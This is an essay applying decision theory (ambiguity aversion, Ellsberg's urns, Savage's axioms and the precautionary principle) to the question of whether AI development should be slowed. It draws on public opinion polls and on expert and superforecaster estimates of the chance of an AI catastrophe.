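# Ambiguity Aversion and Precaution as Reasons to Slow AI

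## What does the public want, and what would make it rational?

Most Americans say that artificial intelligence (AI) is developing too fast. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, but nobody can give a well-founded probability that it will. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, deals mostly with known odds, though a smaller and more disputed part covers unknown odds. Two ideas about choosing when the odds are unknown come up often in arguments over the pace of AI. Ambiguity aversion, a term from economics, is a preference for bets with known odds over similar bets with unknown odds. The precautionary principle, which developed in environmental law, is a family of rules under which a grave and plausible threat justifies protective action before anyone has established its probability.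 The question is whether a rational person facing unknown odds may, or must, share the public's wish for caution.

### What people say

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of them said AI in the United States is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too fast", but the Republican majority is narrow, and the margin of error is wider for a subgroup than for the whole sample.

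Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on the same poll, reports that another 27% thought the pace was about right. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Roughly as many said the same about protecting workers, so unknown odds are at most one motive for these answers. Only about half rated promoting innovation that important, and slightly fewer said so about competing with China.

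Pew Research Center had found almost the same figure seven months earlier. In its *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said too quickly, 2% too slowly and 19% about right, while 16% were not sure. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost nobody undecided. If the two polls are comparable, people who are unsure about AI's pace mostly choose "about right" when they have to pick an answer, and few of them add to the "too fast" share.

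A government cannot tell how much to slow AI from the public's view that it is moving "too fast". According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll report dated 18 September 2026, Americans want to slow AI development but not to stop it. Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. They are hopeful about AI's scientific advances, worried about jobs, and more pessimistic than optimistic overall. Some surveys have found support for stronger measures. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that nearly three-quarters of American adults support slow, heavily regulated development and that just under two-thirds support an immediate pause until safety is proven. These results need not conflict with the CBS poll, since a pause that ends when safety is proven is in principle a delay rather than a permanent stop.

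Many Australians share the complaint. In Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), which covers 2,010 Australian adults, 66% of women and 59% of men said that AI is being introduced too fast. Older Australians were more likely than younger ones to say this, whereas in the AP-NORC poll Americans under 30 were more concerned than those over 60.

Survey questions about the pace of AI are more informative when they mention a drawback of slowing down, because respondents can otherwise say AI is too fast without giving anything up. In the survey behind Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to take their time and get AI right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted speed, even if it led to mistakes. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports a similar split among registered voters: eight in ten favoured a careful approach that manages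 potential risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Most respondents therefore still preferred a slower pace when the question mentioned a drawback. But both questions paired slowness with care and speed with a lack of it, so neither offered an answer for respondents who doubted that slower AI would be safer.

### Risk, ambiguity and ignorance

The American economist Frank Knight drew the basic distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" only for measurable uncertainty. Someone who buys one of 500 raffle tickets faces risk in this sense, because the chance of winning is 1 in 500 and anyone who counts the tickets will agree.

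Knight used the word "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can measure the probabilities. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty or, more often, ambiguity. Under ambiguity, the chooser can list the outcomes but does not know their probabilities, or knows them only within a range. Someone who buys a used car from a stranger knows that it may run for years or break down within a month, but has no record of many identical cars and sellers from which to calculate the odds. A mechanic might estimate the chance of an early breakdown at between 5% and 30%. The narrower the range, the closer the buyer is to facing ordinary risk, while a range of 1% to 99% is hardly better than no information.

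Under ignorance, the chooser cannot even list what might happen. A parent who installed a home internet connection in 1995 could have named a few good and bad results, such as help with homework or a large telephone bill, but nobody foresaw most of what followed.

The fear of an AI catastrophe is mainly a case of ambiguity. People have already identified the bad outcomes they argue about, including loss of control and extinction, but they disagree about how probable these are. There is surely some ignorance about what the possible outcomes are, too, but the decision rules for unknown probabilities mostly need a list of outcomes and are little help without one.

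John Maynard Keynes treated uncertainty as a matter of degree. In a 1937 article on his economic theory, he wrote that roulette is not uncertain in his sense of the word, that life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and that even the weather is only moderately so. His examples of greater uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the date at which a new invention becomes obsolete. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about these, and that there is no scientific basis for any calculable probability.

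Keynes then described three habits that let people act anyway. They assume that the future will resemble the present, that current prices correctly sum up future prospects, and that the majority may be better informed and so is worth copying. He thought all three habits were liable to collapse. The first appears in the argument that AI will not ruin humanity because earlier technologies did not. The third is a reason not to read polls as odds. The finding that 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast does not establish any particular chance of disaster. Opinion is divided even on the simpler question of how much AI will affect Americans' lives. YouGov (2026) found that 19% expect a great deal of impact, 33% some, 26% a little and 12% none.

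Odds can also be ambiguous even when there are many estimates of them. The social theorist Jon Elster pointed out in 1983 that one could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but he doubted that anyone would contemplate acting on it. Odds are unknown, in the sense that matters here, when nobody has good grounds for a particular figure.

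### Expected utility, and two kinds of aversion

The standard rule for choosing under risk is to take the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is to the chooser, all things considered. To find an option's expected utility, the chooser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

A toy version of the choice about AI's pace shows the arithmetic. The utilities are invented, and "dangerous" means dangerous at the fast pace.

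| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Go fast | 100 | −1,000 |
| Go slow | 80 | −200 |

Going slow gives up some of the benefit if AI is safe but avoids most of the damage if it is dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that AI is dangerous. If *p* is 1%, going fast is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89 and going slow is worth 0.99 × 80 − 0.01 × 200 = 77.2, so going fast is better. If *p* is 10%, going fast is worth −10 and going slow is worth 52, so going slow is much better.

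In general, going fast is worth 100 − 1,100*p* and going slow is worth 80 − 280*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 20/820, or about 2.4%. A person who accepts the table and follows the rule should go slow if *p* is above 2.4% and go fast if it is below. Someone who finds 1% and 10% equally reasonable can't use the rule to decide. The standard remedy is to choose a single probability anyway, as one's best judgment, and calculate with that.

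Expected utility theory allows for one kind of caution, risk aversion. Many people would take a certain $50 over a fair coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, even though the average payout is the same. The theory can explain this choice because the first $50 may matter more to a person than the second. If utility is the square root of the money, for example, the certain $50 has a utility of about 7.1, while the toss has an expected utility of 5, which is half of 10. The theory permits risk aversion but doesn't require it. Risk aversion also doesn't depend on unknown odds, since everyone knows the coin is fair.

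Ambiguity aversion is a different attitude. Suppose the same person can win $100 by betting on either the fair coin or an arm-wrestling match between two strangers. She prefers betting on the coin to betting on either wrestler. Risk aversion cannot explain this, because every bet pays $100 or nothing, so the shape of her utility scale makes no difference. She behaves as though each wrestler had less than an even chance, although one of them must win. Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, made the pattern famous in 1961 with bets on coloured balls drawn from urns.

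A person can be averse to risk without being averse to ambiguity, or the reverse. Someone who insures everything may not care whether the odds of a bet are known, while a keen roulette player may refuse to bet on a match between strangers because the odds are unknown.

Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion also differ in the case of AI. Suppose someone accepts the table above and learns that *p* is exactly 2%. Going fast is worth 78 to her and going slow 74.4, so she goes fast. Suppose instead she learns only that *p* lies somewhere between 0 and 4%. The midpoint is still 2%, and if she uses it she still goes fast. If she dislikes ambiguity, she may give extra weight to the bad end, where going fast is worth 56 and going slow 68.8. She then slows down, though only her knowledge of the odds has changed. A risk-averse person might want to go slow even at a known 2%, because she would give a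 catastrophe a lower utility than the one in the table. A person who is sure that *p* is 10% needs neither attitude to prefer going slow. All three would tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast.

### What it would mean for decision theory to support slowing

"Decision theory supports slowing AI" is a loose phrase, and people who use it can mean claims of very different strength.

The boldest claim is that caution is *required*, so that anyone who faces the facts about AI and still prefers the fast pace has made an error of reasoning, like a mistake in addition. Expected utility theory can require a particular choice in this way, but only of people who already hold a probability. Given the table above, a person who puts *p* at 10% must choose the slow pace, and a person who puts it at 1% must choose the fast one.

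A more modest claim is that caution is *permitted*. The standard theory treats risk aversion this way, so a person can prefer either the certain $50 or the coin toss without making a mistake. If aversion to unknown odds is also permitted, then neither the majority in the polls nor the minority who would press on can be dismissed as irrational. Decision theory alone will not settle which of them a government should follow.

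Caution might also be merely *excused*, as an understandable error. Many people fear flying more than driving, and psychologists can explain why, but driving is still more dangerous. If the dislike of unknown odds is a similar error, a government has reason to inform people better and much less reason to base its policy on that dislike.

Ambiguity aversion supports slowing AI, in either of the stronger senses, only if three things are true together:

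1. The odds of an AI catastrophe are unknown.
2. It is reasonable to dislike unknown odds.
3. Slowing AI is the option that this dislike favours.

The argument assumes that nobody has good grounds for a particular probability and that disliking unknown odds is reasonable, and either assumption could be false without the other. If somebody does have good grounds for a particular probability, the choice of pace is a matter of ordinary expected utility. That might still favor slowing down, but not because people dislike unknown odds. If disliking unknown odds is a mistake, the experts' ignorance, however real, is no extra reason for caution. The strength of the conclusion also depends on what "reasonable" means. If it means that a person may dislike unknown odds but need not, it follows at most that a person may want AI slowed.

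The claim that ambiguity aversion favours slowing gets the least attention of the three, perhaps because it looks obvious. Ambiguity aversion favours options whose value depends little on unknown probabilities, and these need not be slow or preserve the status quo. In the table, the value of going fast differs by 1,100 points between the two columns and the value of going slow by only 280, so the value of going slow depends less on the probabilities, but this follows from the numbers chosen for the table. Fortune reported that President Trump has resisted a slowdown on the ground that China would gain an advantage. If he is right, and an American slowdown would give the lead to developers who take less care, the −200 in the table might have to become −1,200. Going slow would then be the worse choice in both columns, and no attitude to unknown probabilities could justify it.

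## Is it a mistake to prefer known odds?

Unknown odds are an extra reason to slow AI only if it is reasonable to dislike them. Since 1961, decision theorists have debated whether it is, mostly by discussing an imaginary bet on coloured balls.

### Ellsberg's two urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked his readers to picture two urns of 100 balls each. The known urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The unknown urn also holds only red and black balls, but the reader doesn't know how many are red, and it could be any number from 0 to 100. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour comes out and nothing otherwise.

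Most people did not care which colour they bet on within either urn. But when Ellsberg asked which urn they would rather use for a bet on red, most chose the known urn, and most chose it again for a bet on black. Some were indifferent between the urns, and a small minority preferred the unknown urn both times.

No probability fits the majority's answers. Let *q* be the chance that a person assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn.

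1. She would rather bet on red from the known urn, where the chance is 1/2. So *q* must be less than 1/2.
2. She would also rather bet on black from the known urn. The chance of black from the unknown urn is 1 − *q*, so 1 − *q* must be less than 1/2, which makes *q* more than 1/2.

*q* cannot be both less than and greater than 1/2. The minority who prefer the unknown urn face the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed. Only people who are indifferent between the urns can have a consistent *q*, which is 1/2.

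### The sure-thing principle

The statistician Leonard Savage proved in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms behaves as if she had a definite probability for every event and maximised expected utility. The choices of Ellsberg's typical respondent fit no such probabilities, so she must be breaking an axiom. It is probably the sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two options must not depend on what happens in cases where both give the same result. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* explains that someone who would prefer one option after learning that an event had happened, and would also prefer it after learning that the event had not, should prefer it before she knows either way. For example, a buyer who would want a house whichever party wins the election has no reason to wait for the result.

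To find the inconsistency, Ellsberg imagined marking each ball with the urn it came from and tipping all 200 into one big urn. In the table below, "known red" means a red ball from the known urn, and so on. The typical respondent prefers option A in the first row.

| Step | Option A wins on | Option B wins on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | known red | unknown red |
| 2. Add known black to both | known red, known black | unknown red, known black |
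| 3. Swap A for an equally good bet | unknown red, unknown black | unknown red, known black |
| 4. Remove unknown red from both | unknown black | known black |

The sure-thing principle allows the changes in the second and fourth rows, because each affects only a case in which A and B pay the same. The third row replaces one bet that wins on exactly 100 of the 200 balls with another that also wins on exactly 100. A person who prefers A at the start must therefore still prefer it at the end, and so want to bet on black from the *unknown* urn, but the typical respondent wants the opposite.

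She can accept the first three rows. In the third, A wins on exactly 100 balls and B on 50 to 150, so A is still the bet with known odds. Her preference flips in the fourth row. According to the sure-thing principle, removing unknown red cannot matter, since both options won on it. But it matters a lot to her, because unknown red and unknown black total exactly 100 balls, and nobody knows how many there are of each.

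### Ellsberg's rule

Ellsberg thought that such people were asking themselves a further question after estimating the odds, about how much their estimate was worth. He proposed a rule to describe them:

value of an option = ρ × *est* + (1 − ρ) × *min*

Here *est* is the option's expected utility on the person's best estimate of the probabilities, and *min* is its lowest expected utility on any probabilities she considers reasonable. The number ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, is her confidence in the estimate. The rule is ordinary expected utility when ρ = 1, and only the worst case counts when ρ = 0, as in the later maxmin expected utility rule.

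Suppose winning has a utility of 100, she thinks the unknown urn has between 40 and 60 red balls, and ρ is 1/2. A bet on either colour from that urn is worth ½ × 50 + ½ × 40 = 45, while a bet on either colour from the known urn is worth 50. She would give up the known urn only if it held fewer than 45 balls of her colour. Ellsberg reported that many people still chose the known urn when its ratio was 49:51 against them, and that seeing a small sample from the unknown urn made them only somewhat less reluctant to use it.

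Ellsberg called this behaviour conservative. People who follow the rule act as if the worst outcome were somewhat more likely than in their best estimate, though they do not expect it to happen.

The rule also gives an answer in the example of AI's pace. Suppose someone's best estimate of *p*, the probability that AI is dangerous, is 2%, and she finds anything from 0 to 4% reasonable. Going fast is better by 3.6 points if *p* is 2% and worse by 12.8 if it is 4%, so under the rule she should go slow if ρ is below about 0.78 and fast if it is above. Two people with the same estimate and range can therefore disagree about AI's pace because one trusts the estimate more, and the rule doesn't specify how much to trust it.

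Ellsberg noticed that his rule would often favour familiar courses of action, whose risks people believe they know, over innovations. He added that people might be deceiving themselves in believing this. AI development is already rapid, so it is not obvious which pace counts as the familiar one.

### Do people stand by the preference?

Savage offered his axioms as norms that a person would want to follow after thinking about them. On that view, Ellsberg's respondents made a mistake, as people do in long division, and should welcome the correction. The French economist Maurice Allais had earlier caught Savage himself breaking the sure-thing principle in a choice between lotteries with known odds, and Savage concluded on reflection that he had made an error.

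Ellsberg reported that a number of sophisticated people reconsidered their preference for known odds in light of the axioms and kept it, some cheerfully and others with regret. Savage still held it when Ellsberg last tested him. Other economists, including Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu, followed the axioms or said they would. These were informal conversations with colleagues, so they show that thoughtful people can hold on to the preference, but not how many do.

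Mongin (2019) recommends that decision theorists revive a 1970s method in which experimenters drew out people's reasons for their choices and used those reasons to judge whether the choices were rational. In a well-known experiment, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) gave 29 people a pair of hypothetical Allais-type choices. Participants who had broken the sure-thing principle then read an argument for it, those who had obeyed it read an argument against it, and everyone chose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common pattern.

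Choices by 29 people between imaginary prizes are weak evidence. Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 participants and real money. Before reading the arguments, 60 participants broke the sure-thing principle, and afterwards 61 did. 32 people had switched to following the principle and 33 had switched to breaking it, so the argument against it was about as persuasive as Savage's argument for it. The odds in these lotteries were known, so the result is evidence about the sure-thing principle in general and only indirectly about the dislike of unknown odds.

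Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck found more support for Savage in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They asked participants which rules they wanted their choices to follow, and 83% picked the sure-thing principle. Three-quarters of these people then broke it. When the experimenters pointed out the conflict, 34% of them changed their choices, 16% dropped the rule, and about half did neither. People seem to like the principle more in the abstract than when they see what following it involves.

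The statistician Dennis Lindley, quoted in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), argued against relying on people's opinions, saying that if their answers to 2 + 2 averaged 4.31, it would be better to teach them arithmetic. The comparison is a little unfair, because hardly anyone who has followed a proof that 2 + 2 is 4 still defends 4.31, whereas some people understand the sure-thing principle and still reject it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein adopt a test from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler: a choice is rational for a person if she does not regret it after somebody has taken her through the analysis. By that test, preferring known odds is a mistake for some people and not for others.

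### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa, an American decision theorist, tried to show such people that they had something to regret. Someone facing the unknown urn can toss a fair coin and bet on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. If the urn holds *r* red balls, her chance of winning is

½ × *r*/100 + ½ × (100 − *r*)/100 = ½

whatever *r* is. The coin turns the unknown urn into a fair bet at no cost, so paying extra for the known urn looks like a waste of money.

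Raiffa took the point further with an argument about an urn with three colours, which Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) call the standard one in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*. Applied to the two urns, the argument is that someone who prefers the known urn for both red and black should also prefer a coin toss between the two known bets to a coin toss between the two unknown ones. Yet both tosses give exactly an even chance of $100, which Raiffa saw as a contradiction.

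Someone who prefers known odds could reply that the coin does not help, because once it lands heads she is left with a bet on red from the unknown urn, which is the bet she disliked. But then her attitude depends on whether the coin lands before or after somebody draws the ball, which is a strange thing to care about.

Someone who prefers the known urn does better to agree with Raiffa about the coin. Ellsberg's rule values the coin-toss bet on the unknown urn at 50, the same as the known urn, because the bet's worst case is as good as its best estimate. A follower of the rule can therefore accept Raiffa's point and still prefer the known urn whenever someone else fixes the colour. But she must deny that preferring each known bet separately commits her to preferring a coin toss between the known bets to one between the unknown bets. That inference assumes something very close to the sure-thing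 principle, which is what the two sides were arguing about.

Raiffa's practical advice still holds despite this reply, but only when a person can bet on either side. Machina and Siniscalchi report that K. R. W. Brewer objected in 1963 that the comparison with a fair coin fails without that choice. Ellsberg did not give people that choice in his questions, and he had said himself that a coin might change their answers if they could choose the colour.

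Brewer's objection is serious in the case of AI because nobody can take the other side of the bet. In the pace example, the mirror image of going fast would be a policy that pays −1,000 if AI is safe and 100 if it is dangerous, and no such policy exists. If one did, a coin toss between the two would be worth −450 in either case, and *p* would not matter, just as *r* does not matter with the urn. This would hold even though humanity will choose AI's pace only once, since Raiffa's coin gives an even chance on a single draw.

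A government could toss a coin between going fast and going slow. That gamble is worth 90 if AI is safe and −600 if it is dangerous, or 90 − 690*p* overall, so its value still depends on *p*, the unknown probability that AI is dangerous. Changing the weights on the coin doesn't help, because both policies do worse if AI is dangerous, and so does any mixture of them. Some measures help mainly if AI is dangerous, such as preparing to shut down a system that has escaped control. They can offset part of the loss from going fast, but they don't make going fast a fair bet.

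Another objection is that the dislike of unknown odds might fade with practice. William Fellner, an economist who discovered the two-urn pattern independently, wondered whether people would gradually lose it as they grew used to such odds. They might with urns, but here it does matter that the choice about AI comes only once, because nobody will have the practice.

### Rigged odds

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that the mistake comes from applying a good rule of thumb where it doesn't fit. In ordinary life, a person who offers a bet often knows more about the odds than the person who takes it, or can change them. The seller of a used car, for example, knows its faults. It therefore makes sense to be wary of unknown odds, but people stay wary in experiments where nobody is trying to cheat them.

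Al-Najjar and Weinstein's best evidence comes from an experiment by the economist Yoram Halevy (2007), which tested participants for ambiguity aversion and for whether they treated a two-stage lottery with known odds as equivalent to a single-stage lottery with the same overall odds. Of those who did, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, and of those who did not, 95% were averse to it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein take this to mean that people who can multiply probabilities also recognize when the rule of thumb doesn't apply. The correlation is strong, but it would also fit if some participants could do the multiplication and still disliked not knowing what their chances would be after the first stage.

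Some aversion to unknown odds is clearly a mistake on any account. *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* reports an experiment with real incentives in which 55% of a nationally representative sample of 708 Americans preferred a bet with known odds to an ambiguous bet that always gave a larger chance of winning. Ellsberg's rule doesn't justify this choice. The ambiguous bet is better on every possible assignment of probabilities, so it is better both on the best estimate and in the worst case, and the rule selects it at any level of confidence. The choice would be much easier to explain as a rule of thumb that people apply without thinking.

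The rigged-odds account doesn't make all wariness about AI a mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call it perfectly rational to avoid a gamble when the party offering it may know the odds better or be able to influence them. The public is in a similar position with AI companies, which know more about their systems than outsiders do and profit from building them quickly. A citizen could reasonably treat the companies' enthusiasm for speed as weak evidence about the danger, and likewise discount warnings from anyone who stands to gain from a slowdown. But she is then revising her estimate of *p* in light of other people's motives. She may end up wanting AI slowed, and ordinary expected utility can explain that preference without any special dislike of unknown odds.

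### Must a rational person have a probability?

Gilboa and Schmeidler, with Andrew Postlewaite, defended the preference for known odds in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009). They argue that a rational person should be able to justify her beliefs as well as keep them consistent. When she has too little information to support a precise probability, they argue, it is more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise.

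Savage's axioms don't help justify a particular probability. They imply that a person has some probability for each event but almost never determine which one, so someone who puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both satisfy them. In the pace example, 1% and 10% call for opposite choices. If a person can't distinguish between the two on the evidence and picks one for the sake of consistency, she has in effect picked her policy too, and the calculation makes that policy look better founded than it is.

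Defenders of Savage can answer that she has to choose a pace anyway, and that a vague belief is no easier to justify than a precise one. They can ask why her reasonable range should stop at 4% rather than 3% or 20%. This is a fair complaint against any exact range or value of ρ. The alternatives to a single probability also involve some arbitrary choices, but that doesn't make the single probability less arbitrary.

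Al-Najjar and Weinstein raise a deeper doubt. If probabilities are only degrees of belief, there is no true probability for a cautious person to get wrong. But even without believing in a true probability, she can see that her evidence would have supported a quite different estimate about as well, and so hesitate before staking a great deal on the one she happens to have.

Even if a person may decline to settle on a probability, it doesn't follow that she should lean towards the worst one, and this limit of the defence matters more for policy. Ellsberg allowed that somebody facing ambiguous odds might instead consider the best expectation that could reasonably be true, and that a rule much like his own would describe that person too. The argument therefore permits hope about unknown odds as well as caution.

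The defence is also stronger for AI than for the urn that started the dispute. Red and black are interchangeable as far as anyone can tell, which is some reason to treat the unknown urn as an even bet. "Safe" and "dangerous" are not interchangeable in this way, so giving each a probability of one half would be arbitrary. Someone who divided "dangerous" into accidents and deliberate misuse, and treated the three possibilities as equally likely, would put the probability of danger at two-thirds.

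## Are the odds of an AI catastrophe really unknown?

Many people have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe. If those estimates rested on good evidence, we could decide how fast to develop AI by comparing expected utilities, and a dislike of unknown odds would be irrelevant.

### How far the estimates spread

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the largest forecasting tournament so far on threats to humanity's survival. Its 169 participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists with proven forecasting records. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 people who attended a summit on such threats in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the newest expert figures, from May and June 2026.

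| Who answered | What AI would cause by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | near 0 | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of human power | 14% | 25% | 50% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | Death of over 10% of people within five years | – | 2% | – |
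| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | – | 10% | – |

These differences affect the choice of pace. Suppose "dangerous" in the pace example means any of these outcomes, so that going slow is better when *p* is above about 2.4%. The middle half of the superforecasters would all go fast, while every safety leader would go slow, since their lowest answer was 5%. About half of the 2022 AI experts would go slow and the rest would go fast.

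Some of the spread comes from who answered. People who already think AI could be disastrous are more likely to make a career of preventing it, and a commenter on the safety leaders' survey guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of the thinking in their field. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the share who gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction also varied with the wording of the question, from 38% to 51%.

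Estimates of smaller disasters are also hard to reconcile. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing one within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%, but they overlap, so the combined chance would be lower. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, however, gave a 62% chance that AI would kill as few as 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. That expert also gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035, which implies only about a 31% chance by that year.

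### Did discussion narrow the gap?

If the evidence pointed clearly to one figure, people who shared and debated it should move towards that figure. The tournament gave participants four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

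The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people it chose because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median "concerned" participant initially gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median "sceptic" gave 0.10%. After eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap.

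The two groups disagreed more about when AI would go badly than about whether it would. The concerned put the chance of a severe outcome within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Severe outcomes included extinction and a major fall in population or well-being. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. A government deciding now how fast AI should develop would find that gap about as hard to plan around as a disagreement over whether the danger exists.

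Stubbornness is another possible explanation. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. People also disagree about questions that have well-supported answers, so lasting disagreement does not by itself show that the evidence is thin.

An outsider can't settle the matter by trusting whichever group predicts better, either. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. That is some reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimates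 of the danger, though a person can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about how dangerous it is.

### Numbers without grounds

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or personal judgment, and that none of these works for human extinction by AI.

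Car insurers can get a usable estimate of a driver's risk by counting the accidents of similar drivers. Nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has happened for forecasters to do the same. They have tried comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but they can't use these cases to estimate how likely people are to build an AI far more capable than themselves, or to lose control of it.

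Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases, as it does with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate how often large ones happen. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI technology and its regulation will develop.

Narayanan and Kapoor show why a forecaster's good record is little help with rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability and another does the same, except that she never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, her error worsens her score on those events by about 0.0025 points on average, or about 0.000025 across all events. Luck moves the score of a single forecast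 by about 0.3, so it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she was the worse forecaster. She could therefore call every one-in-a-million danger a 1% danger throughout her career without anyone noticing.

This is a good argument against relying on any particular figure. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published figures are probably too high, partly because people who worry about AI are drawn to forecasting it. They decline to discuss why the figures might be too low, arguing that anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom bears the burden of proof. That is a respectable political principle, but it isn't evidence about the odds. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. A reader objected in the comments that someone who rejects every estimate of the risk can't be confident that a policy would raise it.

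If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the simplest argument for slowing AI fails, because nobody can put a 10% probability of catastrophe into an expected utility calculation and expect others to accept it. But the odds would then be unknown, as the argument from ambiguity aversion requires.

### Does every choice reveal a probability?

Some economists deny that odds can be unknown in this sense. Milton Friedman wrote in 1976 that he did not think Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty was valid. Following Savage, he held that we can treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal it. A government that accepts the utilities in the pace example acts as if *p* were below 2.4% if it lets AI development go fast, and as if *p* were higher if it slows AI down, even if it says it doesn't know *p*.

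But the probability that a person's choice reveals may have no basis. On Friedman's view, a tourist who turns left at an unmarked fork reveals that she thought the left road at least as likely as the right one to lead to the village. She may have had no idea, in which case another tourist would learn nothing about the road from watching her. Elster's example of democracy in Norway in the year 3000 makes the same point.

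Friedman was talking about how to describe choices, and Knight about whether anyone can measure the odds, so to some extent both can be right. But Friedman's description doesn't fit everyone. The people in Ellsberg's experiment who preferred the known urn for both colours made choices that no single probability can explain. For AI, his argument shows at most that going fast is also a bet, and it gives no reason to think the government has bet well.

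### Why not treat the possibilities as equally likely?

Under an old rule called the principle of insufficient reason, someone who has no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should assign them equal probabilities. But lacking a reason to favor one possibility doesn't give her a reason to think they are equally likely, and the probabilities she gets depend on how she lists the possibilities.

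Whether she gives equal weight to outcomes or to probabilities, her estimate depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she knows nothing about *p* and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, her average for *p* is 50%. If she thinks in orders of magnitude, as people often do with rare disasters, and gives equal weight to each factor of ten between one in a million and certainty, her average falls to about 7%. If she starts at one in a billion instead, it falls to about 5%, even though she has learned nothing more about AI.

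### Pure and bounded uncertainty

Someone can know roughly where a probability lies without knowing its exact value. Uncertainty is *bounded* when the probability falls within a known range, such as 1% to 5%, and *pure* when nothing narrows it down.

Bounds on a probability can settle a decision without an exact estimate. In the pace example, going slow would be better if *p* were certainly between 5% and 60%, and going fast would be better if it were certainly below 1%. Ambiguity makes the choice difficult only when the range includes 2.4%, as the range of expert estimates easily does. A commenter on the safety leaders' survey calculated that extinction estimates in the 2022 tournament ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven people who answered zero.

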